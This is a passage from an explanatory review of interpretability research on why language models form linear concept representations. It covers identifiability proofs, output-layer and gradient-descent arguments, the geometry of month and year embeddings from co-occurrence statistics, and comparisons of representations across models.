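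λ(x) · (γ(y) − γ(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with activations λ′(x) and the same number of dimensions, gives every token exactly the same probability after every text. We can choose as many tokens as there are dimensions and stack their differences γ(y) − γ(y₀) as the rows of a matrix G, with G′ for the second model. The log-odds are equal, so Gλ(x) = G′λ′(x). If G is invertible,

λ(x) = G⁻¹G′λ′(x)

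The matrix G⁻¹G′ is the same for every text, so one linear map converts all the final activations.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to models that have different dimensions or whose vectors do not span the space. In these cases, only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities have to correspond. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in either all or none of the models that make the same predictions. For example, if a linear boundary separates the texts after which a model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from other texts, any model with the same predictions has such a boundary too.

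The theorem explains why models would share a linear property, but not why any model has it. It also requires exactly equal predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have dissimilar representations. Rare tokens may explain this. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their average losses barely differ, but their log-odds for that token differ by about 6.9.

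Real models also have different vocabularies, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In Gorbett and Jana's experiment, matching tokenizers were important, which is at least consistent with the theorem.

### Pressure from the output layer

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why linear directions arise at all. In their simplified model of language, each token stands for a combination of yes–no concepts, and the preceding text determines some of the next token's concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

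Suppose a model's odds of male against female are the same whether or not the person is royal. Then, for every text that leaves gender open,

λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)) = λ(x) · (γ(man) − γ(woman))

Any difference between king − queen and man − woman must be perpendicular to all these activations, so the two vectors are the same within the space that the activations span.

The assumption is strong, because real odds do depend on other concepts. Jiang and colleagues therefore also studied texts that determine a concept's value, such as whether the next word refers to a man or a woman. After a text that calls for a man, the model should make "queen" very improbable compared with "king", and "woman" very improbable compared with "man". For each pair of words, training has to separate the same two groups of texts, those that call for a man and those that call for a woman. Jiang and colleagues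 proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, pushes the difference between each pair's vectors towards the same direction, the one that separates the groups by the widest margin. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for each concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97.

The proof about gradient descent applies to one part of the training problem in isolation, and both proofs cover only the final activations and the unembedding vectors. In Llama 2, the average step from French to Spanish sentences did align best with similar translation steps between words, though less closely than in the simulations. The theory does not explain why the middle layers are often better for probing and steering. It also explains little about concepts such as the truth of a statement, which may not affect the next token.

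### Linear connections inside the model

The argument could extend to earlier layers through attention. Once the weight on each token is set, attention moves information between tokens by multiplying activations by matrices. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that these matrix multiplications and the linear output layer force concepts into consistent directions.

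The main theorem applies when part of the model reads a concept as w · h, where h is the activation. If two texts give the same reading, their activations can differ only perpendicular to w, so the information relevant to that reading lies along w in every context. The theorem assumes that this part reads the concept linearly. MLPs can read concepts nonlinearly, so the theorem cannot show that every concept the model uses has a direction.

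Saurez and colleagues tested the claim more directly by training two-layer transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the linear output layer. In some runs, the model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe reached only about 20% and the numbers did not form a circle. In others, a circle appeared and the probe succeeded. A linear output layer therefore seems to matter. But the runs where the probe failed still had ordinary attention layers, so linear connections inside a transformer are not enough to make its answer linearly readable.

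### Why months form a circle

In models' representations, months form a circle and years form a curve, which none of these arguments explains. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both shapes from how often words occur together.

The explanation starts with static word embeddings. Let M be a table with a row and a column for each word, where the entry for two words is roughly the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. Earlier work showed that standard embedding methods approximately learn the main eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v for which Mv = μv, so multiplying by M only rescales it. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the size of μ.

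Take n words spaced evenly around a cycle and number them from 0 to n − 1. Assume that the entry for two words depends only on the number of steps m between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. Call this entry C(m), where C(m) = C(−m).

Let word j have the value cos(2πj/n). Multiplying this list by M gives word i the value Σ C(m) cos(2π(i + m)/n), where m runs once around the cycle. The formula for the cosine of a sum turns this into

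cos(2πi/n) · Σ C(m) cos(2πm/n) − sin(2πi/n) · Σ C(m) sin(2πm/n)

The second sum is zero, because the terms for m and −m cancel. What remains is the original cosine times the constant μ = Σ C(m) cos(2πm/n), so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine is an eigenvector with the same μ. Together they place word i at

√(2μ/n) · (cos(2πi/n), sin(2πi/n))

which is a point on a circle.

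For the four seasons, suppose M has entries of 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposites. Then μ = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 2, and the circle has a radius of 1. Spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). M has one other eigenvector with a nonzero μ, which gives every season a third coordinate of 1. The dot products then reproduce every entry of M. For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 0 + 1 = 1, and that of spring and autumn is −1 + 1 = 0.

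Waves that go around the cycle two or more times are also eigenvectors. If C falls smoothly with distance, these waves have smaller values of μ and add ripples to the circle. Similar waves produce an open, rippled curve for years, which do not wrap around, and a curved sheet for places on a map.

This also explains how a linear probe can read dates from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding higher-frequency waves improves the approximation. By Karkada and colleagues' bound, halving the squared error takes about twice as many dimensions for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

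The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations for months and years in Gemma 2 2B. The word embeddings departed from the prediction where the assumption fails. For example, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because Wikipedia discusses those years so much.

The circle of months also depends on other words that vary with the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach". When Karkada and colleagues erased the information about pairs of months from M, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. As the number of seasonal words grows, so does μ, while the erased part of M stays the same size.

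The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the match with Gemma is evidence, but not proof, that the same statistics shape a language model. The proofs also concern only the positions of the words, so the theory is consistent with either side of the dispute over whether the arcs between weekdays mean anything.

### How parallel directions develop during training

In real networks, the steps that represent one concept in different contexts are often only roughly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how parallel they become in a simple linear network. The data are red and blue squares and circles. Their abstraction score, α, is the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square for red shapes and the same step for blue shapes.

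In the inputs, let νₓ be the strength of the pattern in which shape and colour interact, divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone. Let ν_y be the same ratio for the outputs the network has to learn. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

If the two steps are perpendicular in the inputs (νₓ = 1) and nearly parallel in the outputs (ν_y = 0.04), the score is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The score reaches 1 only if the inputs or outputs have no interaction.

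The score also predicts how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe trained to separate red squares from red circles is tested on blue shapes, and the blue squares and blue circles are four standard deviations apart along their own step. The probe should misclassify about 2% of the blue shapes if α is 1 and about 16% if α is 0.5. This may explain why truth probes can work well on one task and poorly on another.

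Yang and colleagues also proved that the steps are more parallel in deeper networks and that nonlinear functions make them less parallel. Removing the nonlinear functions improved the transfer of linear probes in Gemma 4. The exact formula, however, assumes squared error, two concepts and an output layer that is always optimal, and these conditions are far from those of language model training.

### Testing the explanations on other models

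The explanations are compatible, but they predict different effects when we change the model or its training:

| Explanation | New architecture | New objective | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal predictions | No effect if predictions and the form of the output layer stay the same | No guarantee if predictions change | No guarantee if predictions change |
| Output layer and loss | No effect on the last layer | Directions may weaken | Directions remain, for whichever concepts predict the next token |
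| Linear connections | Directions may disappear if readouts are nonlinear | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Word statistics | Same shapes | Same shapes if the model still learns the statistics | Shapes follow the statistics |
| Learning dynamics | Depth and nonlinear functions change how parallel the steps are | Depends on the new outputs | Depends on the new inputs |

Models can represent concepts linearly without attention, as Mamba and older recurrent networks do. But training data does not fully determine the geometry. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text. Word statistics can therefore explain why both represented numbers with a period of 10, but not why a linear probe could read the last digit only in the transformer.

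The small recurrent networks that stored lists by magnitude are less of a problem for the output-layer explanation. Only the next symbol has to reach the output layer at each step, so the network can store the rest of the list in another form.

There is less evidence on the role of training objectives. Wu and Khosla's 16 models included some that do not predict the next token, but the average of 0.53 mixes pairs with the same objective and pairs with different ones. Diffusion language models also have concept directions that work for steering, so left-to-right prediction isn't necessary for such directions to form. EmbeddingGemma, which turns a text into a single vector, arranges American states much as Gemma 2 2B does. But Google derived EmbeddingGemma from Gemma 3, so it may have inherited the arrangement from a model trained to predict text.

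The best test so far compares models trained on different data. Among Zhou and colleagues' single-language models, similarity (CKA) was 0.82 between the English and German models but 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic ones. These models share an architecture and objective, so the difference must come from the languages or the texts. Similarity also rose with the amount of training text, although the models trained on the least text were smaller too. Five models from different developers, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, still had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

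Similarity between models seems to depend on what they learn from their data, and not on architecture alone. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a rotation from a small French model to GPT-2 found the right translation for 69% of held-out words. The figure was 25% for an English model that had the same architecture as the French one but had failed to learn English grammar. The gap is large, though the test used only 48 word pairs. A dependence on data also fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that factual relations tend to be linear when their terms often occur together.

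These results favour explanations based on data, but French and English texts describe the same world, so their statistics are similar. A stronger test would train two copies of one model, one on ordinary text and one on text edited so that word use does not vary with the seasons. Deleting sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because the use of words like "ski" and "beach" would still vary with the seasons. If word statistics produce the circular arrangement of the months, only the second copy should lack it.
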